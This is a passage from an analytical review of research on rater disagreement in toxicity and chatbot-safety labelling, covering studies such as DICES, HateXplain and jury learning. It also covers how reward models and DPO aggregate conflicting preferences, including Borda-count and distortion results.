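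Agreement was low on every question. Alpha was highest for whether the slur was derogatory, at 0.19 to 0.33 depending on the slur. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 for whether a moderation system should report the text as hate speech if its author belonged to the community.

Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One tweet mentioned people wanting "a lemonade moment", which one rater took as a reference to Beyoncé and another thought was nonsense. Raters also tended to be more willing to report a text if they assumed its author was an outsider, which is seldom clear from the text alone. But interviews with seven of the raters suggested that personal history mattered too.

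The researchers compared the raters' answers with scores from Perspective API, a tool that rates how abusive a comment is. For texts containing the n-word, the tool's score differed from the share of raters who would report the text by an average of 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. The tool probably flags many texts by Black authors that most of these raters would not report.

The raters were few and came from networks for AI researchers, so they don't represent their communities. They probably had more in common than most members of those communities do, which makes their disagreement more surprising. But some of that disagreement may have arisen because some questions were hard to answer and the raters weren't trained to apply them. Alpha can also be close to zero when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because the answers then vary so little.

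### A hundred raters for each conversation

Most projects collect only three to five ratings per item, too few to compare how different groups of raters judged it. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more in *DICES Dataset*, which covers chatbot conversations rather than social media posts. People had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers, and raters judged its last answer in each conversation for problems such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation.

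One part of the dataset has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in India and the US. In the other part, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of these raters in each combination of age group and race, but later excluded 19 for careless work, which left 104.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. 70% of the Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the white raters. The difference between women (61%) and men (55%) was much smaller.

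The history of lynching in the US could plausibly explain the racial gap, but so could chance. There were only 23 Black and 25 white raters, and the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty, so several of the 350 conversations would probably show one even if race made no difference.

Across the whole dataset, Homan and colleagues found that the effect of race varied with gender, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women, and with how harmful the conversation was. Indigenous raters seemed especially sensitive to severe harm, although there were only ten of them.

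### How a small share of the variance can matter

Hu and Collier used a statistical model to divide the variance in ratings into a part explained by the raters' recorded characteristics, a part explained by the text and a remainder. Every dataset recorded demographics such as age or gender, and some also recorded attitudes or behaviour. The table gives the results for five of their datasets, with voting in a US presidential election for comparison.

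| Judgement | Raters' characteristics | Text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of tweets, US raters | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Toxicity of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, US raters | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Toxicity of tweets, raters in 87 countries | 1.7% | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments, US raters | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Social bias in online posts, US and Canadian raters | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% |
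| Presidential vote in 2012 | 71.9% | Not applicable | 28.1% |

Raters' characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in ratings across the ten datasets. The dataset with the highest figure recorded attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, but the figure was only 4.5% for another dataset that recorded attitudes. The unexplained variance may come from personality, moral beliefs and personal experience, as well as mistakes.

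A small share of the variance can still change many labels. Suppose two groups of equal size call a post toxic with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of the two. The share of the variance in that post's ratings explained by group membership is

$$\frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{4\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

For the lynching conversation, the probability of an unsafe rating was 0.70 for Black raters and 0.36 for white raters. Race explains only 12% of the variance in those ratings, although most Black raters called the conversation unsafe and most white raters did not. If 55% of one group and 45% of the other call a post toxic, group membership explains 1% of the variance, but the two groups' majorities still differ.

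These models can also miss effects that depend on the text. They estimate whether a group gives higher ratings on average, so if a group is stricter about some posts and more lenient about others, the differences can cancel out. Homan and colleagues cite an example in which raters' demographics were related to how they rated anti-Black posts, but less so to how they rated vulgar posts or posts in African American English. Gender differences are inconsistent too. Women gave lower toxicity ratings than men on average in a dataset of Wikipedia comments, but Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study that found no significant differences between men and women on four other tasks.

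Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked at both averages and individual items. They searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where the raters came from. Their model separates each rater's stable tendency (the earlier $\rho_i$) from how unsafe the item generally seems. Adding demographics to the model reduced the unexplained variance in that tendency by 5.25% on average, and by 7.4% for the part of DICES with 990 conversations. These percentages are not comparable with those in the table, because they concern only lasting differences between raters. Even there, the recorded demographics leave most of the variation unexplained.

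The researchers also grouped countries by their answers to an international survey of values. Adding these cultural groups to the model instead of demographics reduced the variance by a similar amount, 5.08% on average. In six of the eight datasets, the cultural groups improved the predictions significantly even after accounting for demographics.

Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries into four quadrants by how traditional or secular their values are and how much they emphasise survival or self-expression. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call it unsafe. For example, one comment criticising the Catholic Church offended none of the eight raters from secular countries high in self-expression, but all five from more traditional countries. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were culturally sensitive.

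That figure is a loose estimate. A quadrant can count as having an unsafe majority with only two "unsafe" votes out of three, so some items probably qualified by chance. With a stricter threshold, the share fell to about 3%. The result is still evidence that the choice of raters changes the label for a minority of items, even though demographics explain little of the overall variation.

### Predicting one person's ratings

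The evidence against demographics as a predictor is stronger for individual ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues warn against the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. In 2023, they trained a model on 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people, with a separate output for each person. They then added components shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, and compared these with components shared by random groups.

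The real groups gave no significant improvement over the random ones. For women, the score for predicting individual ratings was 62.2 out of 100 without groups, 62.3 with gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. But the model was trained on about 22 ratings per person, so it may already have learned anything that gender could have added. The researchers also expect group information to help more when the comments are about the raters' own groups.

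In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a rater's demographics helps a language model predict their ratings. They trained the model on 147,297 ratings from five tasks, including offensiveness and the safety of the DICES conversations, and gave it each rater's age, gender, race and education. For raters who also appeared in the training data, this information improved the predictions a little, but giving the model each rater's ID number improved them much more. For new raters, demographics made almost no difference.

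The improvement for familiar raters came mainly from people with a unique combination of characteristics, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree. Those characteristics were enough to identify each of them. There was no consistent improvement for people with common combinations, so the model had learned about particular people rather than groups.

This is good evidence against using demographic profiles to imitate raters, as some developers do with language models. It is weaker evidence that groups do not differ, because four of the five tasks had only 104 to 506 raters, which limits what a model can learn about how characteristics combine. Other studies have mixed results. Orlikowski and colleagues cite one in which demographics improved individual predictions and rater ID numbers made them worse. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when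 Annotators Disagree* (2024), the best predictions used demographics, survey answers and past ratings together, but demographics added little once the survey answers were included.

### Mistakes, unclear instructions and differing judgements

Better checking helps when raters disagree because of mistakes, but not when they hold different opinions. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) tried to separate these causes in a dataset of Reddit comments in six languages. Three annotators per language first decided whether a comment might be toxic, then described what it implied. Their agreement on toxicity averaged 0.42 on a scale like alpha's.

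For 47 English comments, the annotators reviewed their answers and classified each disagreement. One question was whether the comment made a claim about someone's situation, character or behaviour.

| Result for this question | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Annotators gave the same answer | 38% |
| At least one made a mistake | 11% |
| Answers differed but were all correct | 23% |
| Annotators had different but reasonable interpretations | 15% |
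| Disagreement was at least partly unexplained | 13% |

Annotators could give different answers that were all correct, because a comment can imply several things and the instructions asked only about the main one. For a comment about the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, one annotator recorded that Muslim Turks had come to harm, while another recorded bad behaviour by President Erdoğan. Asking annotators to list every implication would remove many of these disagreements, but probably not those in the fourth row.

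The annotators were judging their own disagreements, which may have made them generous about what counted as a reasonable interpretation. They had already agreed that all 47 comments had a toxic implication, so the percentages describe disagreement about why a comment is toxic and may not apply to disagreement about whether it is toxic.

Whether a disagreement is a mistake also depends on what the raters were supposed to do. Wang and colleagues use a distinction from earlier research between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines. Prescriptive guidelines set one standard, such as a platform's rules, so a disagreement means somebody misapplied the rules or the rules are unclear. Under descriptive guidelines, raters give their own opinions, so disagreement is part of what the project set out to record, and a majority vote would discard it.

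Safety experts also labelled the 350 DICES conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The ordinary raters missed many violations if the labels are meant to reflect the company's safety policy, but the experts were too strict if the labels are meant to reflect what the public considers unsafe.

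The type of guideline should also affect how researchers remove unreliable raters. Homan and colleagues looked for people who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same answer repeatedly or worked at a suspicious speed, then checked their answers by hand before excluding anyone. Frequent disagreement is a reasonable warning sign when everyone is applying one standard, but when the aim is to collect opinions, it can also flag people from a small group with a different view. Asking raters to judge some items twice would be a safer check, because people are more likely to repeat a considered opinion than a careless mistake.

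## What is lost when raters' answers are reduced to a majority vote?

Suppose 20% of people find a certain comment toxic, and a project asks a few people chosen at random to rate it. If $p$ is the share of people who find the comment toxic and $n$ is an odd number of raters, the chance that most of the raters call it toxic is

$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Share of people who find the comment toxic | Majority of 3 says "toxic" | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
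|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |

Adding raters to a majority vote makes the less common view rarer in the labels than it is among people. This is an improvement if the 20% of people who hold that view have misread the comment. Each rater then has a 20% chance of being wrong, and paying for five ratings per comment instead of three cuts the share of wrong labels from 10.4% to 5.8%.

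But the 20% may be the members of a group that the comment insults. If the label should record their judgement, a majority vote misses 90% of such comments with three raters and 94% with five. A panel of five is more likely than a panel of three to include someone from the group (67% versus 49%), but that person is also more likely to be outvoted.

When a rater disagrees with the majority about a comment, the votes on that comment alone don't show whether the rater was careless or belongs to a group the comment insults. Records of who gave each answer could help to tell the two apart, because careless raters make scattered mistakes, while members of an insulted group would tend to dissent on the same comments. A majority label discards that information. Carelessness is unlikely to explain all dissent. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), a survey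 of 17,280 people, found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

### Disputed posts in HateXplain

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that the three raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. On 42.6% of the disputed test posts, raters split only between "hate speech" and "offensive", which the researchers call a concentration at the boundary between the two. The concentration is mild, because raters can split between three pairs of labels and an even spread would put up to a third of the disputes at that boundary.

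The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a language model that developers often adapt to classify text. One learned from the majority labels and one from the proportion of raters who chose each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged these outputs to reach an answer.

| What the model learned from | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Gap in points | Average confidence when wrong about "hate speech" versus "offensive" |
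|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 22.2 | 0.71 |
| Proportions of answers | 80.2% | 57.7% | 22.5 | 0.65 |
| Each rater's answers | 82.6% | 54.5% | 28.1 | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes in training cannot repair the labels, so projects have to change how they collect them. I don't think the results support this. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, so a model that learned to represent the dissenters would score lower. Majority labels from panels of three also depend partly on chance, so they would be harder for any model to predict on disputed posts. The clearest benefit of the alternatives, shown in the last column, is that the model is less confident when it is wrong, which makes it easier to pick out posts for a person to check.

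The researchers also report that the models' predictions matched the majority on about 70% of disputed posts, but the figure in their results table is 55% to 58%. They seem to have reached 70% by subtracting the roughly 30% of predictions that matched a dissenting rater, which would count predictions that matched no rater as matching the majority. Among predictions that matched at least one rater, about two thirds matched the majority. On a post with a two-to-one split, picking one of the three raters at random would match the majority about as often, so these figures do not show that the models' predictions favoured the majority any more than the raters' own answers did.

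The words that HateXplain's raters highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence that they had read the posts properly. For pairs of raters who disagreed over "hate speech" and "offensive", the researchers measured the words both had highlighted as a share of the words either had. The share was at least 30% for 73.1% of the pairs, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These raters were probably reacting to the same language but disagreeing about whether it was hate speech or only offensive, although someone can highlight the right word and still choose a label carelessly.

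With three raters per post, a two-to-one split could be one person's mistake. The dataset also doesn't record the raters' demographics, so the "minority" in the paper's title is whoever was outvoted on a given post, and nobody can tell whether those people belonged to the group under attack.

### What a review of 346 papers supports

Munir and colleagues make a broader case against majority voting in their review of annotation research. They searched 30,897 records from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and grouped the findings of 346 papers into themes. The review shows that treating disagreement as noise is standard practice and that many researchers object to it. Munir and colleagues also point out that teams that want a high agreement score have a reason to drop raters who dissent. But they did not calculate how often majority labels go against any particular group, or by how much.

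Some claims about majority voting go further than their sources. Munir and colleagues, for example, write that it "typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective", and cite two papers. In one, *NLPositionality* (2023), Santy, Liang and colleagues asked 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries to rate examples from two existing datasets. They then measured the correlation between each group's average ratings and the original labels, where 1 would be a perfect match.

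| Volunteers | Social acceptability of actions | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Longest in English-speaking countries | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Longest in Protestant Europe | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| White | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Black | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Latino | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Men | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Women | 0.74 | 0.63 |

These results give some support to "Western" and "White" but none to "male". Some of the differences may also come from group size. White volunteers supplied 1,831 hate-speech ratings and Latino volunteers 239. An average over more people contains less chance variation, so it would follow almost any set of labels more closely. Santy and colleagues did not compare majority voting with other ways of combining answers.

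In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a standard classifier on raters' combined answers and measured how far its predictions were from each person's own rating, on a toxicity scale from 0 to 4. The average error was 1.12 for Black raters, 0.87 for white and Hispanic raters, and 0.83 for Asian raters. Combining the answers seems to have served Black raters badly. The results are not evidence of a male default, because the error was larger for men (0.94) than for women (0.86).

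Munir and colleagues also write that performance drops significantly for marginalised users when their views are averaged out. One of their sources is *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which estimated how often raters would contradict themselves if asked again, removed that noise, and compared a classifier's predictions with each rater's remaining opinion. On a toxicity task where models had reached an AUC of 0.95, even a classifier that reproduced every combined label would score only 0.73 by this measure. The same correction made little difference to tasks such as recognising objects in pictures. This is strong evidence that no single answer can match everyone's view of what is toxic, but the 0.73 covers all raters together, so it does not show whether the classifier performs worse for marginalised users.

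### Keeping the separate answers

Researchers have developed several ways to train models on individual raters' answers. These methods need different data, and all of them still require somebody to decide how to turn the predictions into a label.

| What the model predicts | What the dataset must record besides the answers | What determines the final label |
|---|---|---|
| The share of raters who would choose each answer | Nothing | A cut-off that the operator sets |
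| Each rater's answer | Which rater gave each answer | By default, a vote or average of all the predicted raters |
| The answers of a chosen jury | Which rater gave each answer, and the raters' characteristics | The person who fills the seats |
| Each rater's answer, with parts of the network that specialise in groups | Which rater gave each answer, and the raters' characteristics | Left to the user |
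| Each group's answer to posts about a given group | The rater's group and the group the post is about | The weights that the operator gives to the groups |

A majority vote discards the distribution of raters' answers, which a model can be trained on instead. If two raters choose "hate speech" and one chooses "offensive", the model trains on the proportions 0.67 and 0.33 rather than a single label. Over many comments like the one at the start of this section, the proportion of "toxic" answers averages 20%, and the model learns that figure. From majority votes of three raters, it would learn 10.4%. The operator can then remove anything that at least 15% of people would find toxic, but this would also remove comments that 15% of people misread. A cut-off of 50% would bring back the majority vote.

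In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained a network in which all raters share the part that processes the text, but each rater has a separate output. Training on a rater's label adjusts only the shared part and that rater's output. The network predicts how each rater would label a new text, then takes a majority vote of those predictions.

On seven tasks involving hate speech and emotions, this method did as well as or better than training on majority labels. The spread of its predicted answers also matched real disagreement more closely than the usual measures of uncertainty did. But the method needs many labels from each rater. The 18 raters in the hate-speech dataset had each labelled about 4,800 posts, while the similar model for HateXplain included anyone who had labelled at least 50, which may be one reason that model did poorly. The final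 vote also works against small minorities. If a fifth of the 18 predicted raters find a post toxic, they are always outvoted, whereas they would occasionally be the majority on a random panel of three.

**A chosen jury.** Gordon and colleagues built their system on the survey of 17,280 people, who had rated 107,620 comments, five people to each comment. It works in four steps:

1. The model learns to predict each person's rating from the text, the person's past ratings and their characteristics.
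2. A moderator assigns 12 seats by characteristics such as gender, race and politics.
3. For each new comment, the system draws 100 juries that fit the description and averages the predicted ratings within each jury.
4. The median of those 100 averages is the verdict. A score of 1 or more counts as toxic.

The number of jury seats each group gets can decide the outcome. Suppose members of one group would rate a comment 3 and everybody else would rate it 0. If the group has two of 12 seats, the average is 0.5 and the comment stays up. If it has four, the average is 1 and the comment counts as toxic. Moderators can tie the seats to the subject, for example by reserving some for women when a post is about women. They can also ask for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict.

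The model's average error in predicting a person's rating was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier. A version given people's characteristics but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from using the raters' identities. This fits the earlier evidence that demographics predict an individual's ratings poorly.

Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to choose juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of raters, and their verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on an average of 13.6% of comments. This comparison changed both the jury and the model, although Munir and colleagues cite the difference as the effect of changing the jury. When the jury was the ten people who had actually rated a comment, the jury model predicted their average rating with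 an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier, so some of the 13.6% probably comes from better predictions. Running the same model with the original mix of raters and with the moderators' juries would isolate the effect of the jury.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which part of the network is divided into smaller "experts" that specialise in groups of raters. For each prediction, the model selects two or three experts based on the text, the rater and the rater's demographics. On the same toxicity survey, it predicted ratings better than five other methods, including jury learning, in every demographic group. It did worse than a fine-tuned language model on the DICES conversations, where demographics predicted the ratings only weakly.

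Some combinations of characteristics had very few raters, so the researchers also tested ratings from a language model told to answer as a person of a given background. These matched human ratings moderately well. I would be wary of using them to represent a small group, since there are few real ratings from that group to check them against.

**Rater group and target group.** In November 2026, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, presented a model that takes account of both the rater's group $a$ and the group $t$ that a post is about. It estimates the probability that a rater from $a$ would call the post toxic, then combines the groups' answers:

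$$\Pr(\text{toxic} \mid \text{post}, t) = \sum_a \pi(a,t)\,\Pr(\text{toxic} \mid \text{post}, a, t)$$

The operator chooses the weights $\pi(a,t)$, which add up to 1 for each target group, and can change them without retraining the model. With equal weights, every group's view counts the same. In their tests, Gupta and colleagues gave all the weight to raters from the targeted group.

The F1 score combines how many toxic posts a model finds with how many of its flags are right, and has a maximum of 1. The model averaged 0.65 across four racial groups. A method that adds the rater's group to the text as extra words scored 0.55, and a model that uses only the target group scored 0.49. The share of toxic posts that the first model found differed by at most 17 points between groups, compared with 23 and 29 for the other two. It still found only 53% of toxic posts for the Asian group and 70% for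 the Black group. When software had to guess which group a post was about, its F1 score fell to 0.59.

The method doesn't require knowing who gave each rating, which is better for privacy. It does require enough ratings from each group, and the researchers left out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander people because the data included too few of them. The researchers also tried reducing each racial group's answers to one label before training. This lowered the average F1 score only from 0.65 to 0.64, so most of the benefit in this test came from keeping the groups' labels separate.

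### One post, one decision

A moderation system has to leave a post up or take it down, however many opinions it predicts. This is a fair objection to the idea that keeping disagreement solves the problem. Majority voting is also defensible because, if every person's view counts equally, it leaves the fewest people unhappy with the decision.

The argument is weaker when a mistake harms some people more than others. Suppose leaving a comment up does harm $h$ to each person who finds it toxic, and removing it does harm $c$ to each of the others. If $p$ is the share of people who find it toxic, removal does less total harm when $p\,h > (1-p)\,c$. When 20% of people find the comment toxic, $h$ must be more than four times $c$. A threat against a small group might well meet that condition, and a mild swear word probably would not. We can get $p$ from raters' votes, but someone has to judge $h$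 and $c$.

Keeping the separate answers lets a platform make that judgement later, and differently for different communities. The platform can also send the most disputed posts to human reviewers. A filter that affects only what one user sees doesn't need a single answer for everyone. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that tuning a classifier to individuals improved its accuracy by an average of 86% over using the same settings for everybody. But a personal filter doesn't stop other people from seeing posts that encourage them to attack its user.

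Whoever sets the weights is responsible for the result. Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions, or fill the seats with people who share its prejudices. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that users can challenge it.

### Speaking for a group

Giving extra weight to a group can also stereotype its members. If 55% of a group find a post toxic, a system that defers to the group's majority will remove it, although 45% disagree. The majority then overrules those members, just as the original majority overruled the group. Disagreement among Black, LGBTQ+ and women raters about reclaimed slurs suggests that this is a practical concern.

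Jury learning reduces the problem by predicting each rater's answers and drawing many juries, so a moderator can see how often another jury with the same make-up would have decided differently. The moderator still chooses how many jurors come from each group and still gets one verdict. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) avoids demographic categories by clustering raters by how much they agree with one another. This requires fewer assumptions about what a woman or a Muslim will think, but without demographic records nobody can check whether the people a post attacks had any influence on its label.

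Collecting those records can also harm raters. A dataset that includes their sexual orientation could expose them if it leaked. Muhumuza and colleagues want more raters from targeted communities, but point out that these raters spend hours reading abuse about themselves, often for little pay. The researchers call for proper compensation, content warnings, mental-health support and the freedom to decline.

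## What does preference training do when groups of raters want different things?

Chatbot developers usually pool all their raters' choices to train one reward model, which gets no information about who made each choice.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. If $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the rewards of two answers, then

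$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the probability of choosing the higher-reward response to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

When raters disagree, the same two answers appear in the data with opposite labels. The model does not distinguish between raters, so it fits the data best by matching the overall share of votes. An answer that wins 60% of comparisons scores 0.41 higher than the other. This difference is the same whether every rater leans slightly towards that answer or 60% always choose it and the rest never do.

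### Borda count and the student-aid example

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a merged reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which takes its name from a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the answers in a set of $N$:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b \Pr(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any reward. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that DPO favours answers in the same order.

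Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid scheme for low-income students. Suppose two possible answers have the following utilities for users, from 0 to 1.

| Users | Share | Answer with grant information | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
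| Low-income students | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Other students | 80% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The grant answer has the higher average utility. But if everybody always picks the answer they value more, it loses 80% of comparisons, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much.

Real choices are noisier. Suppose each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, choosing $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(a)-u(b)))$, where $u$ is that person's utility. The higher the noise parameter $\beta$, the more consistently people choose what they value more.

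| Noise parameter | Low-income students choose the grant answer | Other students choose it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 47.5% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 37.8% | 50.1% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 26.9% | 41.5% |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 20% |

Raters with a weak preference often choose the answer they like less, so noise in the labels gives some information about how strong preferences are. More consistent raters would therefore make the result worse for low-income students.

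Training can then exaggerate a modest defeat. Developers usually penalise changes that move the model away from the original one, meaning the language model before preference training. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the best trained model gives $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

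If the original model mentioned grants half the time, $\beta$ is 10 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the trained model will mention grants only 3% of the time, although the grant answer won 41.5% of comparisons. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse". It proposes a different penalty that makes the model give each answer as often as the reward model predicts people would prefer it. Everyone, including low-income students, would then get grant information about 42% of the time.

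### When the merged reward is wrong

A merged reward can still rank answers by their average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does so if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and a mild further condition holds. Ordinary differences in taste may come close to meeting these conditions. The student-aid example does not, because low-income students' utility is 0.48 above average for one answer and 0.40 below average for the other.

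No method can always recover the average from anonymous comparisons. Suppose the low-income students valued the two answers at 0.5 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. Without noise, the comparisons would be the same, but the answer without grant information would now have the higher average (0.48 against 0.42). Shirali and colleagues prove that the problem remains when choices are noisy.

Borda count also depends on which answers raters compare. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which raising a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. To see how often this could matter, they estimated rewards from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and calculated Borda counts from those rewards. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top option for 136. The survey respondents didn't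 compare pairs of options, so these figures depend on the model the researchers used to estimate the rewards.

Borda count can favour answers that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. Yet medium summaries win just over half of their comparisons with either of the others, so DPO favours them.

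Raters can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. A rater whose favourite answer has one close rival could claim to prefer even a bad answer to that rival, which would lower the rival's Borda count.

### How much average utility can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio called distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{highest achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}}$$

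If the chatbot never mentions grants, its distortion is 0.52/0.40, or 1.3. A method's distortion is the worst such ratio it can produce across all possible populations of users, given unlimited comparisons.

They compared RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in their analysis, with Nash learning. Nash learning uses no reward scores. It looks for a model that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other model that developers would permit. Most of the bounds use one quantity:

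$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

The last column of the table uses a $\beta$ of 4.6, at which someone choosing between the best and the worst possible answers picks the worst one 1% of the time.

| Method | Worst-case distortion | At $\beta = 4.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per rater and many possible answers | At least $D(\beta)$ | At least 2.34 |
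| Nash learning | $D(\beta)$ | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO, with no limit on how far training moves the model | At most $2D(\beta)$, and at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large | At most 4.7 |
| RLHF and DPO, with a limit | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ | No general ceiling |

The ceiling of $2D(\beta)$ comes from Alipour and Goyal (2026), *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*. Gölz and colleagues had proved a ceiling of $D(\beta)^2$, which is higher once $\beta$ exceeds about 3.8. At a $\beta$ of 10, the new result lowers the ceiling from 25 to 10. Alipour and Goyal also found that voting rules that use only each person's favourite option do much worse, which is a reason to collect comparisons.

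The proof for Nash learning is short. For utilities between 0 and 1, a straight-line bound limits how far an answer's chance of winning can exceed one half:

$$\sigma(\beta(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac14 u - \ell v\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}$$

Let $u$ be the utility of the Nash model's answer and $v$ the utility of an answer from the best permitted model. The Nash model wins at least half of the comparisons between these answers, so the left side averages at least zero, and the right side must too. The best permitted model's average utility is therefore at most $1/(4\ell) = D(\beta)$ times the Nash model's.

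To prove that no method can do better, Gölz and colleagues describe a population whose comparisons contain no useful information. Suppose $\beta$ is 4.6 and 2.3% of users value one special answer at 1 and all other answers at 0, while everybody else values the special answer at 0 and the other answers at 0.01. Every comparison then splits evenly, so the comparisons can't be used to identify the special answer, although its average utility is 0.023 and that of the others is 0.010.

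RLHF can fail much more badly when developers limit how far training moves the model. Suppose $\beta$ is 10 and there are three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Two people in 10,000 value $b$ at 1 and both $a$ and $c$ at 0. Everybody else values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve $c$, which loses about 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons with $b$ and about 2.2 of every 10,000 with $a$. The reward model therefore scores $b$ above $a$.

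If the original model almost never writes $c$, and the limit prevents training from changing that, the choice is between $a$ and $b$. RLHF selects $b$, which has an average utility of 0.0002, even though $a$ has an average utility of 0.1, 500 times as much. Selecting $b$ benefits only two people in 10,000, so RLHF doesn't always favor the majority.

This failure requires raters to compare answers that the original model rarely writes. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that this mismatch between the comparison data and the model causes the exponential growth. They studied a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. In a representative case, its distortion is roughly proportional to $\beta B$, where $B$ bounds the difference between an answer's log probability in the comparison data and in the original model. With no mismatch, the distortion grows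 only in proportion to $\beta$, as it does for Nash learning. Developers can reduce the risk by asking raters to compare answers that the original model wrote.

### What a worst-case bound means in practice

A worst-case bound limits how bad results can be but doesn't predict how bad they will be. The proof of the lower bound uses a population in which almost everyone gets almost nothing from any answer, which is unlikely to be true of a chatbot's users. A plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences", which seems fair as a statement about average utility.

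But a group can fare badly even when average utility is high. In the example, the distortion of 1.3 is far below the ceiling, yet low-income students get a utility of 0. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient.

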